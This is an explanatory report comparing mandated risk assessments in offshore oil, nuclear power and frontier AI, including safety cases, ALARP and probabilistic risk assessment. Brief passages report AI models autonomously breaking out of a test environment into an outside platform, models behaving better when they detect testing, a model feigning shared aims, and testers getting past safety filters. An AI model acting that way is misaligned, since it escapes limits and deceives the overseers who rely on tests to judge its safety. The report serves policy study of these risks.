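# Legally Required Risk Assessments for Frontier AI and the Safety Regimes They Could Follow

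## What a regulatory risk assessment is

A regulatory risk assessment is an assessment of possible harm that a law requires and attaches a consequence to. In many countries, operators of offshore oil platforms, builders of nuclear reactors and makers of new medicines must each produce one in some form. Some laws only require the company to publish the assessment, while others forbid it to operate or sell until a regulator agrees. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write similar requirements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The safety regimes of older industries are obvious examples to draw on.

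### Hazard, safeguard and residual risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a tank of pressurised ammonia. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) gives the usual formula as the probability of an event multiplied by the measurable harm it would cause. A safeguard reduces the likelihood of the harm, its severity, or both. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguard in place.

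Suppose the tank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rupturing in any year, and a rupture would kill 20 people. The risk is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 expected deaths a year. The operator then fits a second relief valve, which cuts the chance of a rupture to 1 in 10,000. A rupture would still kill 20 people, so the residual risk is 0.0001 × 20 = 0.002 expected deaths a year. If the valve costs $90,000 a year, the operator pays $5 million for each death the valve prevents.

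The operator needs an acceptance criterion to decide whether 0.002 is low enough, or whether $5 million is too much to pay. This is a line between tolerable and intolerable risk, and somebody must choose where to draw it. Multiplying probability by deaths also hides differences that matter to most people. A 1 in 10 chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet few governments would treat them alike. Finally, the 1 in 1,000 figure needs a source, which for tanks and valves is a long record of failures.

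### From a company's own assessment to a legal duty

Companies, including AI developers, assess risks even when no law requires it, because accidents bring lawsuits and lost business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and handling severe risks from its models. A company that writes such a policy purely for itself decides what it covers, who may read it and when to change it. A law takes some of those decisions away from the company, and how many depends on the law's legal force. Legal force has roughly five grades, from weakest to strongest.

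| Legal force | What the company must do | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Make the assessment public | Publishing nothing, or something false |
| File | Send the assessment to a regulator | A missing, late or false filing |
| Follow | Carry out the safeguards it has described | Acting against its own document |
| Have it checked | Let a regulator or outside assessor test it against the evidence | Refusing access, or leaving faults uncorrected |
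| Have it accepted before acting | Wait for the regulator's consent | Starting without consent |

The US National Environmental Policy Act is near the bottom. It requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before a project begins, in order to start a public argument. Kaminski reports that critics object that the process does not limit the project itself, so an agency may describe serious damage and then go ahead. American drug law is at the top, because a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence on its safety and efficacy and approved it. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 fell in between. It would have let the makers of some high-risk systems certify themselves and sent others to private inspectors, which Kaminski calls licensing "ultra-lite".

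A higher grade does not always mean a stricter law. If a regulator has no standard for refusing consent, requiring a company to get that consent may restrain it less than requiring it to follow its own safeguards under threat of large fines. The grades can also conflict. Managers who expect to publish every problem they find have a reason to look less hard, which is the standard business argument against disclosure. But if the assessment stays private, outsiders cannot judge whether the company did it honestly.

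For frontier AI, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed introducing these grades one at a time. A developer would first notify the government of a planned training run, the long computation that produces a model. Later it would have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and independent assessors would give feedback or do the assessment themselves. Eventually the developer might need the regulator's approval before starting the run, and the regulator might decide separately whether the finished model could be sold. Belfield expects the added burden to be small, since developers already plan such expensive runs with care. That seems right for a filing but is less convincing for approval, where a developer's main burden is waiting while its competitors carry on.

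### Six questions for any such law

Whatever the industry, a law that requires a risk assessment has to answer six questions.

1. **Who is covered?** The law may name an activity, a type of product or a size of company.
2. **What must the company assess?** This could be a single product, a site or the way the whole organisation works. The law must also say which harms count.
3. **How much risk is acceptable?** Some laws give a number and some give a verbal standard. Others are silent, which leaves the company to draw the line.
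4. **Who checks?** The checker may be the company's own staff, a private assessor or the regulator.
5. **What follows in law?** The answer is one or more of the five grades above, together with the penalties behind them.
6. **When must the company redo the assessment?** The trigger may be a date, a change to the product or an accident.

AI rules have tended to leave the third question open. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In the four older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing the technology's benefits against its harm. Companies must then show that their products meet that level, and outside bodies inspect them at the start and again later. Özcan found that AI developers mostly govern themselves. They watch for loosely defined warning signs and may respond with loosely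 defined measures. Kaminski noticed the same gap in AI legislation. The laws and drafts she studied cover the assessment process in much more detail than the result a company has to reach.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to assess

An AI model is the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering biology questions, and other companies adapt it to their own uses. Laws usually identify the frontier models among these by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield explains that a rule tied directly to dangerous abilities would be better aimed, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even release, whereas they know the amount of computation in advance. This proxy works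 as long as models become more capable mainly through more training computation, and Belfield concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken it. It has already weakened somewhat because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

The main evidence about a model's dangers comes from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a program with known security flaws and count how many it exploits. Results are often inconclusive. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

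A law also has to decide whether it covers internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without a public release. A model can cause harm before it is released. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the American developer OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models, acting on their own and outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

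An engineer assessing a relief valve knows its purpose, can list the ways it fails and can look up how often similar valves have failed. Someone assessing a general-purpose model has much less to work with. Users find purposes that the developer never listed, new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably in training, and developers understand the inner workings of their models poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and, unlike a valve, may behave better when tested. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them if the assessment turns out to be wrong.

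For frontier AI, the assessor has no dependable source for the likelihood (1 in 1,000 in the ammonia tank example) and no firm upper limit on the number of deaths (20 in that example). The likelihood depends partly on what malicious people decide to attempt, which records of past failures don't capture.

### Arguments for risk regulation, and its blind spots

The main alternative is to wait for harm and let courts award damages. Kaminski lists reasons many scholars, herself included, have wanted more than this for AI. Victims struggle to prove what caused their injury when the system is opaque, and programmers often could not have foreseen it. Expert evidence is expensive. Some harms stay hidden for years or are spread thinly over many people, so a company has little reason to count them among its costs. Rules that apply in advance avoid the problem of proof and can change the design before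 anyone gets hurt. Catastrophic harm poses a further problem for lawsuits, because the damages could exceed what the company can pay.

A duty to assess also suits a government that knows less than the companies it regulates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. An assessment duty requires developers to produce some of the missing evidence, and lawmakers can impose it before they know enough to write detailed technical rules.

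Kaminski objects that calling a harm a "risk" is a choice that brings "policy baggage" from other fields. Risk regulation typically assumes that people will use the technology and tries to fix it, so it tends to neglect the possibility that some uses should not happen at all. It also adds up effects across a population, so a large benefit to many can outweigh a grave injury to a few, and standards built around an average person can fail anyone who differs from that average.

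Risk assessment also tends to favour whatever can be counted. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber's observation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. Numbers can also conceal judgements. To set human limits for chemicals in food from animal studies, American regulators settled on a safety factor of one hundred. This was largely a decision about how much caution to apply, though it looked like science. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls this the "science charade", and one of its effects is to keep political choices away from voters who might dispute them.

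Lastly, an assessment does not compensate people the product injures, and it can even prevent them from claiming compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices displaced injury claims under state law. Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information about what is going wrong. They can try to keep the rules current by revising them with industry, but this gives companies a chance to shape the rules in their own favour.

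Kaminski was writing mainly about software that screens job applicants, allocates health care or drives cars, and her points apply unevenly to frontier AI. The assumption that the technology will go ahead is strongest where a company need only publish or file an assessment, and much weaker where a regulator can refuse consent. The measurement problem also differs, because mass deaths are easier to count than unfairness or lost dignity, but the likelihood of a deliberate attack using an AI model is about as hard to estimate as that of a terrorist attack on a reactor. Her point about compensation applies fully unless the law expressly allows lawsuits.

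She still wants lawmakers to use the approach, but with more of its tools, including licences with conditions, monitoring after release, recalls and fixed points at which a system must shut down. She also wants them to add individual rights and liability.

### AI law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, but federal review is voluntary, so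 developers currently need no federal consent to release a model. Congress is considering several drafts that take different approaches. A bipartisan House draft would set aside state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

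## Offshore oil: the operator must argue that its platform is safe

On 6 July 1988 a gas leak caught fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. The explosions and fires killed 165 workers and two rescuers. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) called it the world's worst offshore accident. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the day shift had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and that the night shift, unaware of this, had started the pump. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent such mistakes, but staff had not followed it properly.

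British rules at the time specified equipment and construction in detail, and inspectors checked platforms against them. An operator could comply without working out how its own platform might kill the people on board. Cullen's 1990 report recommended requiring operators to do that work and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A platform would not be allowed to operate until the regulator had accepted its safety case. In April 1991 the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, and preparing for safety cases became a top priority (Barrell, 1992). The first safety case regulations followed in 1992.

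### What a safety case contains

The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before starting work. For oil and gas, HSE and the responsible government minister jointly decide whether to accept the safety case.

The operator must show that its management system, including its control of contractors, is good enough to keep it within the law, and that it has arrangements for audit. It must also show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences of each, and chosen suitable measures to control them. The legal definition of "major accident" covers fires, explosions, well blowouts and structural failures that could kill or seriously injure someone, and any other work accident that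 kills or seriously injures five or more people.

A schedule to the regulations lists the facts that must support the argument, including the maximum number of people on board, the weather and seabed conditions, the equipment for controlling wells, and the refuge where staff would shelter from fire and smoke. The operator must also summarise how workers took part in preparing the case.

An independent verifier examines the parts of the platform, including software, whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. The operator selects the verifier, but no one may examine work they were responsible for, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier expresses about the checking scheme.

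Officials judge the safety case against HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, a set of 36 principles. HSE issued them in 2006 under earlier regulations and still lists them as guidance. *APOSC* calls for a systematic search for hazards, including combinations of events such as a gas leak followed by a failure to shut off the leaking section. It also warns operators against dividing a risk into pieces so small that each looks trivial while the total remains substantial.

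### Review, revision and suspension

HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) allows about 180 days to review the safety case for a new production platform and 90 for most other submissions. In the first two weeks, a manager reads the case and may return it if it has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then examine their own topics and write to the operator with issues to resolve. Their findings go into a recommendation, and a separate decision-maker accepts or rejects the case in the last five days.

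Once its safety case is accepted, the operator commits an offence under the 2015 regulations if it does not follow the safety procedures in the case, unless following them would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the case. The operator must review the whole case at least every five years. It must also get fresh acceptance for a material change, such as moving the platform, and normally has to apply three months ahead. The regulator can demand revisions at any time. If it finds them unacceptable, it may suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

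Between reviews, if an activity significantly raises the risk of a major accident, the operator must reduce that risk to "as low as is reasonably practicable", if necessary by stopping the activity. It must tell the regulator within 24 hours of acting.

### ALARP and the cost of a life

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is Britain's main acceptance criterion for industrial risk. The test comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the judgment, which requires the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse a safeguard only by proving that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a safeguard is still compulsory when the sacrifice is somewhat greater than the benefit.

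ALARP applies in full to a middle band of risk. Risk above the band is unacceptable, and cost may be irrelevant. Risk below it is broadly acceptable, though the operator must stay watchful and take easy precautions. The offshore industry has typically set the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an individual worker dies from any of the job's dangers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives a stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and treats about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for anyone.

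To measure gross disproportion, analysts divide the cost of a safeguard by the value of the harm it averts. If the ratio exceeds a "disproportion factor", the operator may leave the safeguard out, according to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry summary of HSE's views. HSE has no formula for the factor, but its nuclear inspectors have used starting points of 3 for risks to workers and 2 to 10 for risks to the public. Offshore, HSE values a life at £1 million and regards 6 as the minimum factor, partly because a single fire can kill many people.

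Suppose a platform has 100 people on board and the operator is considering a fire wall to protect the refuge.

| | Without the wall | With the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a fire reaches the refuge | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Deaths if it does | 50 | 50 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A worker who spends half the year on board has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in this fire without the wall (1/5,000 × ½ × ½). That is within the 1 in 1,000 limit, provided the worker's other risks do not push the total over it, so whether the operator must build the wall depends on the ALARP test. Over 20 years the wall averts 0.15 deaths, worth £150,000, and multiplying by 6 gives £900,000. The operator has to build the wall if it costs £600,000, but has grounds to refuse if it costs £3 million, which is 20 times the benefit.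 These costs are net, because HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to subtract whatever the operator itself gains, such as lower costs for replacing damaged plant. For simplicity, the example ignores discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of fire without the wall, given in the first row of the table. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 and the wall still removed three quarters of it, the wall would avert 0.75 deaths. The operator would then have to spend up to £4.5 million, so the £3 million wall would be compulsory. For this reason HSE wants operators to vary their assumptions, especially when they use the calculation to reject a safeguard. It also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument, or as a reason to fall below established good practice.

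### Has the regime reduced harm?

In the foreword to the 2006 principles, Taf Powell, then head of HSE's offshore division, reported substantial improvements in managing offshore risk and a corresponding fall in incidents. Powell believed the 1992 regulations had played a significant part. This is weak evidence because it is a regulator's view of its own work and the foreword gives no figures. The safety case was also introduced alongside a new regulator, in an industry shaken by the recent deaths of 167 people, so it is hard to tell which of these led to the improvements.

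Disasters are too rare to show whether safety cases work. If an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha happened once every 30 years on average, a 20-year period without one would occur by luck about half the time. The problem extends to other industries. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

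The evidence of how safety cases fail is clearer. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had most likely met a hot pipe. He found that this danger had been in the design for decades and that a competent safety case would have caught it.

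The Nimrod Review traced this failure to the people preparing the safety case, who assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years and saw their job as documenting that. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" but presented the work as complete, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it. No outside regulator had the power to reject it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for cases like this, in which the writers only confirm what they already believe.

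Any safety case can fail this way, because the people who write it start from the conclusion they have to reach. The offshore rules counter this with a verifier, published principles and a regulator that can keep the platform from operating. How well this works depends on whether the verifier and the regulator know enough to find the hazard that the operator missed.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

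When only four AI developers had published safety frameworks, Buhl and colleagues proposed that safety cases also be used for individual AI models. Their version has four parts.

- The scope describes the model, its safeguards, who can use it and which later changes would require a new case.
- The objectives say what "safe enough" means.
- The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it.
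- The evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports those claims.

A company could use the safety case to decide whether to release a model. A government could at first only collect cases, and later use them to judge whether developers had met a legal duty to manage risk. Buhl and colleagues preferred safety cases to detailed rules for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, developers know more than regulators, and the few companies involved have the resources to do the work. They also warned that regulators would rely more on judgement and might treat companies inconsistently, and that outsiders would struggle to check long and partly secret documents.

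One illustration defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Experience alone could not show that a model's risk is below this threshold, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. Nuclear engineers estimate comparably small probabilities by combining the failure rates of many parts, but nobody has such rates for an AI model.

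Buhl and colleagues expected developers to avoid the problem in early safety cases by arguing inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to use it for one. They also expected this argument to stop working as models improved. For biological weapons, it began to fail in 2025, when test results became inconclusive. A developer that can no longer claim inability has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model can be trusted, and the methods for supporting either claim were much less developed.

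The idea has still spread to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, object that AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. Engineers in older industries begin a safety case with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system retires. Aircraft engineers, for example, base their case on choices made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases have mostly argued that testers could not find anything dangerous in a finished model. A case that followed the older method would also cover earlier choices, such as whether the developer removed material on weapons from the training data.

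This criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommended starting the case during development and updating it after release. It applies better to later work that treats the decision to release a model separately. Feakins and colleagues are also right that AI lacks the industry standards from which other engineers derive specific safety requirements, and that nobody has settled which hazards a case must cover or who decides. Their sample argument divides "no catastrophic impact" into two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They use the sample to show the form of a case, not to establish that any actual model is safe.

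The two groups also disagree about how to prevent paper safety. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party could write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that risk cases and safety cases would work badly together. Since AI developers hold most of the information, paying a third party with access to the model to write a risk case seems worth trying.

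### Looking for hazards systematically

A safety case can only address hazards that someone has identified. Offshore operators use established methods to search for them, such as going through the plant section by section and asking what would happen if pressure or flow were too high or too low. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no structured method in detail.

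Mylius recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and car design. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, including people, software and the model itself. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if it does not happen, happens when it should not, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these failures.

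For example, staff may need to suspend a user who is asking a chatbot for help with a dangerous virus. They might never suspend the account, or they might suspend a vaccine researcher by mistake. They might act after the user already has the answer, or restore the account too soon. When the analysts examine why staff might act too late, they might discover that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

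In a pilot at Google on the reliability of an online service, two engineers using STPA part-time for five months found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA would make a safety case more complete, but it identifies ways for things to go wrong and doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it wouldn't supply the probabilities that an acceptance criterion like the one above requires. It is also easier to apply to the system around a model than to the model's inner workings.

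### Where an AI safety case is weakest

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Its argument might run like this:

1. The model's filters block almost all requests for dangerous help. Testers spent 2,000 hours trying to get past them and found three ways, all of which the developer has closed.
2. Staff detect and ban anyone who gets past the filters within a day. They managed this in nine drills out of ten.
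3. A novice with one day of help could not make a weapon. Five biologists agree.
4. The chance that this release leads to an attack killing 1,000 people is therefore below 1 in 10 million a year.

Each of the first three steps has some supporting evidence, but less than it appears. Closing three routes does not rule out a fourth. One miss in ten drills is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Relying on the tests also means assuming that the model behaves in use as it did when tested.

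The biggest gap comes before step 4. To get a yearly probability, the developer would need to know how many people will try and how skilled they are. It also could not simply multiply the failure rates of its safeguards, because the failures are connected. Someone clever enough to defeat the filters is probably also better than average at avoiding the staff. A platform operator can assess its fire wall more easily, because a fire does not search for weaknesses or learn from earlier attempts.

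An honest developer could replace step 4 with a weaker conclusion that a reviewer could check, for example that its safeguards are at least as good as any now in use. But that conclusion would only compare the developer with others, and would not establish whether the risk is acceptable.

### ALARP when the worst outcome has no limit

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, a conventional risk assessment would appear to assign it infinite severity. They propose reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard under which a developer might still deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

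The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test cannot by itself help a developer choose between safeguards if the possible harm is infinite. The test requires an operator to adopt a safeguard if it costs less than the value of the harm averted multiplied by a disproportion factor. Any reduction in the probability of an infinite harm, however small, has infinite value. The developer would then have to adopt every safeguard with a finite cost, including never releasing the model.

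Putting a finite price on extinction makes it possible to calculate how much spending an AI safeguard justifies, but the result isn't useful because nobody can currently tell whether a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion or one in a million. Eight billion lives at £1 million each come to £8,000 trillion. With a factor of 6, the smaller reduction justifies spending £48 million and the larger justifies £48 billion.

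Limits on individual risk are also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year would put every person at HSE's limit for the public, yet it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. A law on frontier AI would need a separate limit for catastrophes, and a legislature would have to choose it openly because it cannot be derived from a cost-benefit calculation.

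Below such a limit, part of ALARP could still work. HSE starts from good practice and turns to calculation mainly where good practice is unclear or out of date. An AI regulator could likewise require every developer to adopt any safeguard that a competitor has shown to be workable, unless the developer proves that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Applying that rule would not require an estimate of the probability of extinction. However, it would hold developers only to the industry's current best practice, which might not be enough. Where good practice is missing or inadequate, HSE expects the operator to assess the significance of the risk systematically, and doing that for extinction would require the probability, which is unknown.

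## Nuclear power: calculating the chance of an accident

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for a regulator to estimate a plant's risk by counting them. Nuclear engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the frequency of an accident from the sequences of events that could cause it and the failure rates of the parts involved. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to leave records, so engineers can use PRA even for an accident that may never have happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has used the method since the 1970s.

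### From a power cut to a damaged core

The steps here follow the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Analysts first name the outcome to prevent, normally damage to the fuel in the reactor's core. They then list the initiating events that could start an accident and estimate how often each happens. For each event, they draw an event tree, which splits at every safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails.

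Analysts find the chance of failure at each branch by drawing a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a whole system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They then multiply the probabilities along each path through the event tree and add the results for the paths that end in core damage. The total across all initiating events is the plant's core damage frequency.

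A loss of grid power, for example, can lead to an accident because the fuel keeps giving off heat and needs cooling even after the reactor shuts down. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC guide (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), uses an example frequency of 0.05 losses of power a year, or one every 20 years on average. The other figures below are invented.

The plant has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails 1 time in 50 when needed. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can still cool the core, but it fails 1 time in 20. The pump's controls run on batteries, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that the crew does not restore power before the batteries run out. The fault tree for the generators is simple. Both must fail, so the probability is 1/50 × 1/50, or 0.0004.

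| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 | Core safe |
| Both generators fail, the pump works, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.8 | 0.0000152 | Core safe |
| Both generators fail, the pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.2 | 0.0000038 | Core damage |
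| Both generators and the pump fail | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 0.0000010 | Core damage |

The two core damage rows add up to 0.0000048 a year, or about 1 in 210,000. A real PRA contains thousands of such sequences. It may also estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm, but these estimates grow more uncertain at each stage because they depend on things like the wind.

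Multiplying 1/50 by 1/50 is only correct if the generators fail independently. A single cause, such as contaminated fuel, could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If that happens on 1 in 1,000 occasions, the chance of losing both generators rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and core damage becomes three and a half times as likely, at about 1 in 60,000 a year.

### How the method entered American regulation

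The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors before the NRC, chose a set of "credible" accidents, such as the break of a large cooling pipe, and required every plant to withstand them. It did not calculate the probability of accidents. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, reports that some experts consulted in the 1950s refused to estimate the chance of a disaster because giving a number would imply that the chance could be known. In the 1960s a contractor estimated it at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year. At the lowest estimate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between major accidents. The Commission rejected these results and attributed much of the error to common-cause failures.

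After a senator demanded to see an unpublished accident study, the Commission started a new one in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. The study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had focused on. It also estimated that accidents would be more frequent than experts had expected, but that most would have less severe consequences.

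Officials oversold the results. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Commission, had told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. The study's estimates were less certain than poker odds, because Rasmussen's team had examined only two reactors and lacked good data on many failures. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study had also dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and had considered only reactors running at full power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically.

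Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators misread a small loss of coolant and made it worse. The study had been the first to show the importance of this kind of accident. Rasmussen's team had ranked the dangers better than it measured the total risk, and the ranking was the part plant owners could have acted on.

The NRC first settled how much risk was acceptable in its 1986 safety goals. Under the first goal, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents Americans generally face. If the risk from those other accidents is 1 in 2,000 a year, the risk from the reactor should be at most 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer.

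Deaths are difficult to calculate, so the NRC mostly uses easier stand-ins. Özcan gives the American benchmarks as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material. France sets the core damage benchmark at 1 in 100,000, while Britain relies more on ALARP. In the worked example, the loss of grid power alone uses up about 5% of the American core damage benchmark, or 17% once the common-cause failure is included.

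Özcan overstates the legal force of the American figures by describing them as requirements that operators must show they meet. Siu and colleagues treat core damage frequency as a rough indicator of whether a plant meets the safety goals, and emphasise that the NRC does not base decisions on risk results alone. The NRC's 1995 policy statement encouraged wider use of PRA, as far as methods and data would support it, but did not require it.

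### What still rests on fixed rules

American licensing still depends heavily on engineering rules that don't require calculating an overall accident frequency. Designers must show that a plant can withstand a list of design-basis accidents, the successors to the old "credible" ones. Under the single-failure criterion, which the American Action Forum describes as the traditional requirement, a reactor must still be able to perform its safety functions if any one component fails. Federal regulations also call for defence in depth, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations, defines as two or more independent layers of protection, with no exclusive reliance on any single layer. The stated purpose is to compensate for uncertainties, so a second layer can still help if the first was miscalculated.

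PRA has changed many of these rules. Calculations showed that a total loss of power contributed heavily to risk, and in 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to withstand one for a set period. Other calculations led the NRC to relax requirements for controlling explosive gas in certain reactors, because the required measures would not have worked in the accidents that mattered most. Anyone seeking approval for a new reactor design must now describe their PRA and its results.

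Owners of existing plants also use PRA to support requests for changes to their licences, and the NRC regards an increase in core damage frequency of 1 in a million a year as small. The estimated change in frequency is more trustworthy than the estimated total, because most of the model's errors appear in both the before and after figures and largely cancel out.

The NRC's rules have begun to give PRA a larger role. In May 2025 Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a new and optional route to a licence. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that PRA is largely complementary under the two older routes but central under Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as safety-critical and how the plant prepares for emergencies. Applicants under Part 53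 propose their own risk measures and targets. The text in the eCFR requires the targets to be acceptable to the NRC. In 2026 the NRC issued a draft guide on what it would accept, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

Even Part 53 keeps some fixed limits, including a dose limit of 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) for design-basis accidents, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

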